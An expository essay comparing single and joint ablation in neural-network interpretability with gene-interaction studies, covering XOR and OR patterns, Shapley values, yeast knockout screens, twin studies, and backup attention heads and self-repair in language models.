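As with loci, averaging over B can cancel the effect of A only if the sign of that effect depends on B. Of the three patterns, this happens only under XOR, where A helps when B is off and hurts when B is on. At a keep rate of one half, these two effects cancel exactly.

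Random ablation finds OR pairs but misses XOR pairs. It also gives the same value, 1/2, for AND, OR and addition, so it can show that a component matters but not how. Together, ablating one component and restoring one component distinguish all four patterns.

The last two tests come from game theory, where the components are players and the output is what a group of them can achieve. With a keep rate of one half, every group of the other players is equally likely, and the resulting score is the Banzhaf value. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes this value as a player's average contribution over all groups that do not contain it. In a vote, it is the probability that a player casts the deciding vote.

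The Shapley value was designed to divide the gains from cooperation fairly. Players join one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the average change in output when it joins. With two components, A and B, A is equally likely to join first, changing the output by f(1,0) − f(0,0), or second, changing it by f(1,1) − f(0,1). Under XOR these changes are 1 and −1, so A's Shapley value is zero.

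The Shapley value equals a player's effect averaged over keep rates, a result that *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. If each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, a player who arrives at time t finds each of the others already there with probability t. Its average contribution at that moment is therefore its effect at a keep rate of t, and averaging over arrival times gives the Shapley value.

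### Keep rates and genotype frequencies

The keep rate plays the same role for components as genotype frequency does for loci. In the disease model M170, the contrast at the first locus was 1 − 2h, where h is the share of people who are heterozygous at the second. This is the XOR formula with h in place of r. When all the alleles are equally common, the contrast is zero at both loci and an association scan detects neither. The contrast is also zero for both components of an XOR pair when each is kept half the time.

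An intact model is like a population in which everyone has the same genotype at the second locus. In such a population, h would be 0 or 1, so the contrast at the first locus would be as large as possible and M170's effect would be visible at that locus alone.

M1, in which only people homozygous for the risk allele at both loci fall ill, corresponds to OR. If being homozygous for the risk allele at a locus counts as having a broken component, a person stays healthy as long as either component works. With allele frequencies of 0.1, 1% of people have a broken second component, so r is 0.99. The effect of breaking the first is 1 − r, or 1%, which is the marginal penetrance found earlier. If the second risk allele did not exist, r would be 1 and the first locus would have no effect, just as ablating one component of an OR pair has no effect while the other still works.

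Geneticists can still find the loci in M1 easily by starting from patients. Researchers studying a network could similarly ablate components at random, collect the runs in which the behaviour failed, and look for components that were ablated in all of them. If each component is kept with probability 0.99, an OR pair causes a failure in only one run in 10,000, so most of the effort would go into finding failures.

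A part's effect can depend on the state of the other parts, even when the rule connecting them stays the same. Jansma shows this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In Rule 90, a cell's next state is the XOR of its two neighbours. Switching on either neighbour turns the cell on if all the cells are off, but has no effect on average if the cells are on or off at random.

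### Larger sets

With n components and a keep rate of r, the effect of any one component is rⁿ⁻¹ if the behaviour needs all of them (AND) and (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ if any one is enough (OR). For a generalised XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of components work, the effect is (1 − 2r)ⁿ⁻¹.

With more than two components, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ. If any one of ten components is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512, because the other nine are rarely all off at a keep rate of one half. In a three-way XOR, each component has a Banzhaf value of zero but a Shapley value of 1/3. The Shapley value averages a component's effect over all keep rates r, and here that effect is (1 − 2r)², which is never negative and so doesn't cancel out. In a two-way XOR the positive and negative effects do cancel, so the Shapley value is zero.

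Tests of pairs can fail on the three-way XOR too. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that several standard scores for pairs are exactly zero for it. When the third component is off, the other two form an ordinary XOR, with an interaction term of +2. When it is on, they form the opposite pattern, with a term of −2, so the average is zero if the third component is on half the time. This is the network counterpart of the disease that affects people heterozygous at an odd number of three loci. Tests that start from the intact model avoid this cancellation because the third component is always on.

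The calculations so far assume that the rest of the model works normally, but random ablation damages it too. Suppose the behaviour needs either A or B, along with k other indispensable components. At keep rate r, the effect of A is then (1 − r) times r to the power k. With 20 indispensable components and a keep rate of one half, the effect is about one in two million, because almost every run loses at least one of those 20. The effect is largest at a keep rate of k/(k + 1), which is about 95% in this example, where it reaches 1.8%. Random ablation is therefore better at finding redundant components when it leaves most of the model intact.

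The Shapley value of A in this example is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), or 1/462, compared with about 1/20 for each indispensable component. A scored zero under single ablation and now scores above zero, but as a redundant component it still ranks far below the indispensable ones.

### Single and multiple removals compared

A simulation of yeast metabolism shows the same imbalance. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) used a model with 619 genes to compare single knockouts with Shapley values estimated from multiple knockouts. Single knockouts identified 131 genes that contributed to growth and multiple knockouts identified 215, so testing genes one at a time missed at least a third of the contributors. But the 101 genes that were essential on their own accounted for about 95% of the total contribution, so the missed genes contributed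 little by this measure.

Single knockouts did much worse at identifying the genes yeast needs to make each of 41 cell constituents, such as a particular amino acid. For some of these tasks, they revealed only 20% of the contributing genes, which accounted for 40% of the total contribution. Deutscher and colleagues suggest that growth looks simpler because it is an AND of all the tasks. A gene that is indispensable for any one constituent is therefore indispensable for growth, and little of the total contribution is left to be assigned to other genes.

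The method also works on living organisms, although nobody can test every combination. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applies it to five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, using results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations and a statistical model to predict the rest. The paper also reanalyses experiments in which a laser had destroyed some of the neurons that worms use to move towards chemicals. These covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight neuron pairs. One pair had a negative Shapley value, meaning that the worms did better on average without it.

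Researchers can test far more combinations in an artificial network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. The researchers removed each neuron and each connection alone, and then in many combinations. Removing only the output neuron for "no action" had almost no effect on the score, yet that neuron had the highest Shapley value.

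That neuron inhibits itself through a loop and also receives an excitatory input. Cutting the loop did more damage than cutting any other connection, because the neuron became overactive and the player froze. Cutting only the excitatory input did no harm, and cutting both connections restored normal play. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion restores function lost to the first.

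Let a stand for the loop and b for the input, and count normal play as 1. Then f(1,1), f(1,0) and f(0,0) are 1, and f(0,1), with the loop cut and the input intact, is 0. The loop's effect is r when the input works with probability r, and the input's effect is −(1 − r) when the loop works with probability r. Their Shapley values are 1/2 and −1/2. This matches what Fakhar and Hilgetag found, including the large negative value for an input that looked irrelevant when they cut it alone. The pattern differs from the mirror image of XOR, in which cutting the input alone would also have stopped play.

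Similar reversals occur in a language model. Aghilar and colleagues studied ten attention heads in GPT-2 small that help with indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence that breaks off at "John gave a drink to" with the other name mentioned in it. They tested all 1,024 combinations of working and ablated heads, and measured how strongly the model preferred the right name. Head 10.0 (the first head in the eleventh layer, since both counts start at zero) reduced the preference by 0.24 when the other nine were ablated. It raised the preference by 0.78 against the most favourable background, where a background is a combination of working and ablated states for the other nine heads. Four of the ten heads helped against some backgrounds and hurt against others, although for one of them the harm was tiny. Each head's range of effects runs between the extremes among 512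 backgrounds, most of them heavily ablated, so it shows what the head can do but is weak evidence of how often that happens in normal use.

Aghilar and colleagues describe three of these heads, including 10.0, as nearly invisible to ordinary patching. But their single-head score restores one head while the other nine are ablated. This is the test with a keep rate of zero, which cannot detect AND patterns. Ablating the same heads in the intact model could give a different result.

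### XOR in the task

XOR is also famous in the history of neural networks because a network with a single layer cannot compute it. According to *The XOR Problem*, a university course text, this result helped to bring about the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest that began around 1969. Ma (2025) explains the limitation in *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks*. If the four possible pairs of inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, the two pairs with an output of 1 are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. A network with one additional layer can compute XOR.

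That XOR is between inputs, and the components that compute it need not form an XOR pattern. Consider a network with two hidden units:

output = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Intact output | First unit zeroed | Second unit zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
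| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The intact network is correct on all four inputs, and zeroing either unit causes errors, so single ablation detects both. If any output above one half counts as a 1, the network without its first unit always outputs 0, which is correct for two inputs. Without its second unit it computes OR, which is correct for three. With both units zeroed it is again correct for two. The interaction term is the accuracy lost by zeroing both units minus the sum of the losses from zeroing each alone, so it is 1/2 − (1/2 + 1/4) = −1/4, a weak version of the AND pattern.

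The numerical output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, so the two units do not interact in it. For any given input, zeroing both units changes the output by the sum of the changes from zeroing each alone. The interaction in accuracy comes from comparing that output with the right answer.

Words can combine in similar ways. Jansma added words to phrases such as "this movie is" and measured how positively a sentiment-analysis model scored the result. The model treated both "not" and "bad" as negative, but their interaction in "not bad" was strongly positive. In "horribly bad", the two words were largely redundant. A model must handle such combinations, but it can do so with components that single ablation detects, as in the XOR network.

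### Cancellation over inputs

Single ablation can miss a component whose effects have opposite signs on different inputs and average to zero. An association scan can miss a locus for the same reason.

Suppose one component outputs m₁, another outputs m₂, and the model multiplies them to get y = m₁m₂. m₁ and m₂ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Mean ablation of the first component replaces m₁ with its mean, 0, so y becomes 0 on every input and no longer carries any information about the input. The average change in y is still zero, because y was +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, but the average squared change is 1.

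| Ablation of m₁ | Average change in y | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with its mean, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace with its value on a random input | 0 | 2 |

The inputs here correspond to the population in M170, but the researcher can see the change on every input before averaging. Squaring the changes or measuring the right answer instead of the raw output can each reveal the component without joint ablation. Yamakoshi and colleagues score each sentence by how strongly the model favours the correct person. A head that pushes towards Paul when Paul is right and towards George when George is right therefore counts as helpful both times, even though its average push towards Paul could be zero.

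### What "necessary" means

Cancellation of this kind is a measurement problem, but redundancy is harder to avoid. Redundancy is an old problem for philosophers who define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024) argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that neural network researchers had adopted this definition along with its weaknesses.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have shattered it, neither rock was necessary, so by the definition neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's passes through where the bottle stood. Suzy's rock caused the breakage but was not necessary, because Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later.

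Backup heads are cases of preemption. Mueller expected ablation to find the component that normally produces the output and miss only its backup, but this happens only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, ablating either component alone changes nothing, as in the OR table. If the backup recovers only 70% of the lost output, ablating the main component causes a drop of 0.3, ablating the backup causes none, and ablating both causes a drop of 1. The interaction term is then 0.7, the part of the main component's contribution that single ablation misses.

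Mueller also pointed out that dependence is not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Only a boulder with no ducking is fatal, which gives the same table as the loop and the exciting input in the game-playing network. A component can therefore have a strong influence inside the model even though removing it does not change the output.

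Mueller argued that missing a few components can matter even when a circuit explains the behaviour well, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the omissions would then be systematic. Ablation can miss redundant components even when effects are matters of degree. Two components that push a third towards its maximum can each have a very small effect while the other is active, and researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below a threshold.

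Mueller's remedy was to test each component in both directions, by ablating it when it is active and activating it when it is not. A component would count as a cause if either test changed the behaviour. For two components, ablation detects the AND pattern and activation detects the OR pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar distinction between activations that are necessary to maintain a behaviour and those that are sufficient to restore it. Under AND, each component is necessary but not sufficient, and under OR, each is sufficient but not necessary.

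In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that the effects of parallel causes might usually add up, so that ablation could still detect each one. The following year, Chen and colleagues reported OR gates in GPT-2 small. Almost all the connections into an OR gate came from components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. GPT-2 small is small by current standards, but the finding suggests that the components single ablation misses often duplicate a function it could have found elsewhere in the circuit.

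## Double knockouts and the frequency of gene interactions

Biologists have searched for redundancy on a much larger scale than network researchers have, by deleting genes two at a time. A gene knockout resembles an ablation more closely than a population scan does, because the researcher removes the gene from cells that are otherwise genetically identical. All the other genes remain, so the keep rate is 1, although a living cell can adjust to the loss by using them differently.

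### Synthetic lethality and suppression

Two genes are synthetic lethal if cells survive the deletion of either one but not of both. This is the OR pattern, with survival as the output. The human genes CNOT7 and CNOT8 are nearly synthetic lethal. In *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening*, knocking out either gene alone had little or no effect on cultured cells' growth, but knocking out both slowed it significantly.

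In suppression, a second deletion repairs the damage done by the first. *Synthetic rescue in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Choi and Chung, 2026) reviews such cases in baker's yeast, including the genes TOP3 and SGS1. Yeast without TOP3 grow very poorly, but deleting SGS1 as well restores almost normal growth. The SGS1 protein helps create tangled DNA structures that the TOP3 protein helps resolve. Without TOP3, the tangles build up and poison the cell, but they don't form if SGS1 is also deleted.

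Deleting SGS1 alone does much less harm than deleting TOP3 alone, so the pair resembles the loop and the excitatory input in the network that played Space Invaders. Suppression, in which a second deletion reduces the harm from the first, matches XNOR (the inverse of XOR) only if the second deletion is also harmful on its own. In that case, single knockouts detect both genes, but in ordinary suppression they can miss the gene whose deletion reduces the harm.

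Yeast geneticists measure fitness by how fast a colony grows, with normal growth counted as 1. If two deletions act independently, the fitness of the double mutant should be the product of the two single-mutant values. The interaction score is the observed fitness minus this product. The values below are made up to show how the patterns differ.

| Pattern | Without A | Without B | Without both | Expected | Score |
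|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OR** (synthetic lethality) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **AND** (both genes serve one function) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | +0.24 |
| **Suppression** | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| **XNOR** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | +0.96 |

These scores measure growth, whereas the interaction term in the previous section measured loss of output, so the signs are reversed. A negative score means the double mutant is sicker than expected, as happens when two genes are redundant. A positive score can come from AND, suppression or XNOR, so counting positive interactions does not give the number of XNOR pairs.

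### Yeast with two or three genes deleted

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested most pairs of yeast genes. They used robots to cross thousands of mutant strains and measured the growth of about 23 million double mutants, covering 5,416 genes. Yeast cannot live without essential genes, so the researchers used versions of these genes that work poorly at warmer temperatures and grew the cells at a temperature that weakened but did not kill them.

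The double mutants showed about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, or roughly 2.4% and 1.5% of the total. Not all of the negative interactions reflect redundancy. At the intermediate threshold, a growth defect only 0.08 larger than expected could count as a negative interaction. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes, and 63% of pairs from the same essential protein complex interacted negatively. The cell needs the whole complex, so weakening it in two places does more harm than the two separate defects would predict, even though the genes do not back each other up.

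Synthetic lethality between nonessential genes is better evidence of redundancy. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of synthetic lethal pairs among nonessential yeast genes at about 10,000. Yeast have about 5,000 nonessential genes, which form about 12.5 million pairs, so fewer than one pair in a thousand is synthetic lethal.

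That is a small share of the pairs, but each gene belongs to thousands of pairs. Only about 20% of yeast genes are essential on their own, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that a minimal yeast cell would need more than 70% of yeast genes once interactions between pairs are taken into account. Deleting every gene that looked dispensable in single knockouts would therefore kill the cell long before the last deletion.

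Three-gene interactions are harder to survey because yeast have about 36 billion possible triples. Kuzmin and colleagues chose 182 pairs of genes, made strains with both genes deleted or weakened, and crossed each strain with about 1,200 other mutants. To isolate the three-way effect, they subtracted the part of each triple mutant's growth defect that its single mutations and pairwise interactions could explain. Of 195,666 triple mutants, 3,196 (1.6%) still grew worse than those effects predicted.

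About two thirds of these interactions worsened an existing pairwise interaction. The remaining third, about 0.5% of the triples tested, appeared among genes with no matching pairwise interaction, and are this experiment's closest counterpart to a jointly necessary set of three. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that the whole genome contains about 100 million negative three-gene interactions, about a hundred times the number of pairwise ones, but about 25% weaker on average. The estimate extrapolates from a small sample, and the screen missed about 40% of real interactions. About 20% of those it reported were false.

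### Duplicated genes

Many redundant genes arose when a stretch of DNA was copied, leaving two versions of the same gene. These duplicates, called paralogs, can take on different functions over time. In *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention*, Kuzmin and colleagues (2020) tested how far 240 pairs of dispensable yeast paralogs had diverged in function.

They reasoned that if two paralogs still do the same job, deleting one changes little, so interactions with other genes that depend on that job appear only when both paralogs are deleted. The pair should then have many three-gene interactions. If the paralogs have diverged, each should have two-gene interactions of its own. Three-gene interactions made up a low share of the total for about two thirds of the pairs and a high share for the other third. Substantial redundancy can therefore last a long time, though most of these duplicates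 have largely lost it.

Biologists can now run similar experiments in human cells with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) used a cell line with only one copy of most genes. They made 222 lines that each lacked one gene, then knocked out some 17,300 other genes in each line and compared the effects with those in normal cells. About 89,000 of the roughly 4 million pairs interacted, a little over 2%. According to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026), the map covers about 2.5% of all human gene pairs.

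In the same cell line, only about 22% of single knockouts significantly changed growth. Billmann and colleagues also compared human gene pairs with their counterparts in yeast. Pairs that interacted negatively in one species did so in the other more often than expected by chance, but this was not true of positive interactions.

Screens that focus on paralogs find redundancy much more often. Harle, Offord and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs*, tested 472 pairs in 27 skin, lung and pancreatic cancer cell lines and found that 117, about a quarter, were synthetic lethal in at least one line. They had chosen the pairs as likely candidates, so this fraction is not an estimate for human genes in general. The pairs included 262 that were paralogs with closely matching proteins and a counterpart in flies and worms whose loss is lethal.

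More than half of the 117 pairs were synthetic lethal in only one to five lines. Some of this variation is probably experimental. Of the pairs that Harle and colleagues identified and other researchers had already tested in the same line, 14 had been positive in the earlier work and 24 had not. But some of the variation reflects real differences between cells. SAR1A and SAR1B were synthetic lethal in 25 lines and did not qualify in the other two because one of the genes was already essential on its own in those lines.

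Harle and colleagues chose 95 of their candidate pairs by searching single-knockout data from 274 cell lines for genes that mattered more when another gene was inactive or nearly so. A single knockout can reveal a redundant gene if its partner is already missing, so repeating the test in many kinds of cell can reveal redundancy that a test in one kind would miss.

### Why populations look additive

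Gene interactions that appear in knockout experiments can be hard to detect in natural populations. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, argued that most genetic variance in a population is additive even if the genes interact. They attributed this to one allele being rare at most variable positions in the genome. If nearly everyone has the same genotype at the second locus, a variant at the first has nearly the same effect in everyone, and a simple sum of effects fits well.

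M170, the exclusive-or disease that affects people heterozygous at exactly one of two loci, shows how strong this effect can be. The table divides the variance in who gets the disease into its components, assuming the same allele frequency at both loci.

| Frequency of the rarer allele | Additive | Dominance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| 10% | 45% | 13% | 42% |
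| 30% | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same rule produces the disease in every row. At an allele frequency of 1%, a geneticist who measured only variance would conclude that the two loci barely interact.

Redundancy is also hard to see in population data because people who lose both genes are rare. In M1, only people with two broken copies of both genes fall ill. At allele frequencies of 0.1, interaction accounts for 98% of the variance in M1, but the total variance is only about 1/2,000 of that in M170. Redundant pairs could therefore be common in the genome and still contribute almost nothing to the differences between people.

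Twins provide the main direct evidence on additivity. Identical twins share all their alleles and fraternal twins share half on average, so if effects add up, identical twins should be twice as similar as fraternal twins. Interactions increase this ratio, because fraternal twins are less likely to share a whole combination of alleles than a single one. The ratio is 4 to 1 if all the variance is additive-by-additive, and 16 to 1 for M170 with equally common alleles. *Considerations in the search for epistasis* (Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues, 2024) cites a large analysis of twin studies in which the data for 69% of traits fitted the 2 to 1 ratio. For some others, including depressive disorder and atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), identical twins were more than twice as similar.

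Balvert and colleagues caution that data consistent with an additive model do not show that the model is correct. One reason is that growing up together makes both kinds of twins more alike, which lowers the ratio of the identical-twin correlation to the fraternal-twin correlation. If additive effects account for 30% of the variation in a trait, additive-by-additive interactions for 20% and the shared home for 10%, the correlation between identical twins is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. Between fraternal twins it is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. The ratio is 2 to 1, although interaction makes up 40% of the genetic variance.

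Another reason is how geneticists define the components. Zan, Forsberg and Carlborg (2018) explain in *On the Relationship Between High-Order Linkage Disequilibrium and Epistasis* that the standard models fit additive effects first and treat dominance and interaction as deviations from them. Anything a straight line can capture therefore counts as additive, even if it arises from dominance or from interaction between genes.

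Still, the claim that interactions explain much of human heredity needs positive evidence, and there is little so far. The variants that association scans have found account for less of the variation in most traits than twin studies attribute to genes. Epistasis might explain this gap, but Balvert and colleagues acknowledge that searches for epistasis have largely failed to close it. Additive effects too small for current studies to detect could also explain the gap.

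### Looking for XOR in rats and mice

Part of the difficulty may be that geneticists usually search for only one form of interaction. The standard method predicts a trait from the number of copies of an allele at each locus and the product of those two numbers. Batista, Madar and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction models matter*, replaced the product with the M170 rule, an XOR term that is 1 for animals heterozygous at exactly one of the two loci and 0 for all others.

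They applied both versions to body mass index in rats and mice, using about 10,000 loci, or 50 million pairs, and at least 1,000 animals of each species. The XOR version found many more significant pairs in both species, including almost all of those found in mice. In rats, the two versions often found the same loci, but mostly in different pairs.

These results show that the choice of interaction term matters, but not that XOR is common. The model has a term for the number of alleles at each locus but none for dominance. The XOR term is correlated with heterozygosity at one locus unless half the animals are heterozygous at the other. A single gene whose heterozygotes are unusually heavy or light could therefore make the XOR term significant without any interaction. A significant XOR term also does not imply pure epistasis, since either locus may have its own effect as well.

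### A human case with a laboratory test

Interactions found in population data are more convincing if an experiment on the genes confirms them. Kay (2026), in *Behind the Science*, describes such a test by Euan Ashley's group at Stanford, which studied thickening of the heart muscle. The researchers used nearly 30,000 heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They narrowed 15 million genetic variants to about 1,400, then used a machine-learning model to rank possible interactions among them. The results pointed to three genes, TTN, CCDC141 and IGF1R.

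The group then silenced pairs of these genes in lab-grown heart muscle cells and photographed the cells as they flowed through a narrow channel. Silencing any two of the three genes significantly reduced the cells' enlargement. Changing only one gene had relatively little effect, according to Kay. If so, the pattern is closer to OR than to XOR, because either gene in a pair is enough to sustain most of the enlargement. The search started from variants already associated with heart thickening, so it would probably have discarded a purely epistatic pair at the first step.

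### How two markers can imitate an interaction

An apparent interaction that hasn't been tested in the laboratory may come from a single gene. Association scans detect variants they don't measure directly through linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of particular alleles at different positions to occur together. Sometimes two markers together track an unmeasured variant better than either does alone, so they appear to interact even though the effect comes from that one variant.

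Suppose a harmful variant occurs only on chromosomes that carry allele a at one marker and allele b at another. People with only a or only b are unaffected, so the data look like an AND interaction between the markers, although neither marker has an effect. According to Zan and colleagues, this may explain many of the interactions between nearby markers that Hemani and colleagues had reported. Wood and colleagues had already raised that possibility after finding unmeasured variants in the same regions.

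Zan and colleagues checked how often this could happen in thale cress, a small plant whose genome researchers have sequenced in hundreds of wild strains. In a sample of 100 strains, 20% of the unread variants they examined were each closely tracked by a pair of markers, even though at least one marker was more than a million DNA letters from the variant. The problem was less severe with 728 strains but still common. An apparent interaction may therefore be false even when the two markers are far apart. Knockouts avoid the problem because the researcher knows which genes are missing.

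An XOR pattern is harder to produce this way. The unread variant would have to occur with both AB and ab but not with Ab or aB, whereas a new mutation starts on a single chromosome with one combination of markers.

### How common are redundancy and XOR?

Few pairs of genes are redundant, but many genes are redundant with some other gene. The estimates for a minimal yeast genome suggest that about half of all yeast genes look dispensable only because other genes are present.

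The yeast data give only a rough upper limit for XOR. About 1.5% of the double mutants grew better than expected, and these include AND pairs and one-sided suppression as well as any XNOR pairs. In an XNOR pair, losing either gene alone must also be harmful. By Kuzmin and colleagues' figures, that is true of about 2,000 of the 6,000 yeast genes under standard laboratory conditions, so only about one pair in nine could be XNOR.

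There is also reason to expect few such pairs. If a cell grows as well without both genes as with them, natural selection does little to preserve either, unless the pair is useful in some other environment. The same applies less strongly to redundant genes, since the cell can lose either one but not both.

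## Redundant attention heads in language models

Unlike geneticists, who looked for redundant genes deliberately, researchers studying language models found redundant attention heads unexpectedly. In 2022, they removed the three heads that seemed to produce a model's answer, and the answer hardly changed. Researchers later found that many models partly compensate for a removed head, but only some of that compensation comes from backup heads.

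### The name-moving heads of GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does the indirect object identification (IOI) task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The margin, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's, averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

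The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer a final group of three "name movers" away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the correct name's logit.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, one head at a time. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and continued this way towards the input.

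Several heads shared each job in the circuit, so the researchers checked whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. They repeated their scan on the ablated model and found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effects, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, while the rest attend partly or mainly to the wrong name. The negative name movers also lowered the right name's score less than before, and one began to raise it.

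### A test for missing parts

Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness, meaning whether it performs like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. This test cannot detect missing backups. The 26-head circuit fell short of the model's margin by 0.46, while a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second test, completeness. The researcher removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compares what is left. If C is the circuit, M the model, K the set of removed heads and F the average margin, the gap is

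|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If a circuit is complete, removing any set K of its components from both the circuit and the full model should leave only a small gap between their performance. Suppose a model contains two independent sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task (the OR pattern). A researcher who has found only the first will have a faithful circuit. But if K is the whole first sub-circuit, removing it leaves nothing of the researcher's circuit while the model still works, so the gap is large.

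A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and then each class of heads in turn, and the gaps were small. They also built sets one head at a time, adding whichever of a few randomly chosen heads widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. One of its sets combined two name movers with three heads from much earlier in the circuit. The circuit was therefore still incomplete even with the backups added, which the random sets and the tests by class had not revealed.

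### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as GPT-2 small. The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole layers instead of single heads.

"The Hydra Effect" compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablating a layer also disrupts the later layers that use its output. But after one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more than before, much as the mythical Hydra grew new heads. In the middle layers, such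 responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network on its own, with a similar effect, but they call this conjecture.

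Part of the 70% came from weaker suppression of the model's preferred answer rather than from layers taking over the lost work. Some late MLP layers normally suppress that answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they suppressed it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. The share of the compensation due to reduced erasure grew with depth, and for layer 23 of 32 it was almost all of the compensation.

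Backups and erasers hide different things. The table compares the earlier backup, which recovers 70% of the lost output, with an eraser that offsets 70% of the loss. The first component directly adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and each number is the drop in that logit.

| Second component | Ablate the first | Ablate the second | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backup**: adds 0.7 once the first is gone | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
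| **Eraser**: subtracts 0.7 while the first works | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

The interaction term is 0.7 in both cases, but single ablation misses only the backup. Ablating the eraser alone raises the logit, so a researcher who tests each component will notice it. The drop of 0.3 from ablating the first component is also a fair measure of that component's effect in a model that has the eraser. With a backup, the same 0.3 leaves out most of the pair's combined effect. Measuring how much a model compensates therefore does not show how many components single ablation misses.

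### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether models also compensate for the loss of a single head, and whether they do so on ordinary text. They ablated heads one at a time in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, mostly on a million tokens. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair.

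Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size just before the output. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the output. For example, suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing that head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does.

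Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The rescaling matters less when researchers measure the margin between two answers, because it then multiplies a much smaller number. If the margin is 3 and the head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head and scaling up the rest by 2% lowers the margin by 0.45 instead of 0.5.

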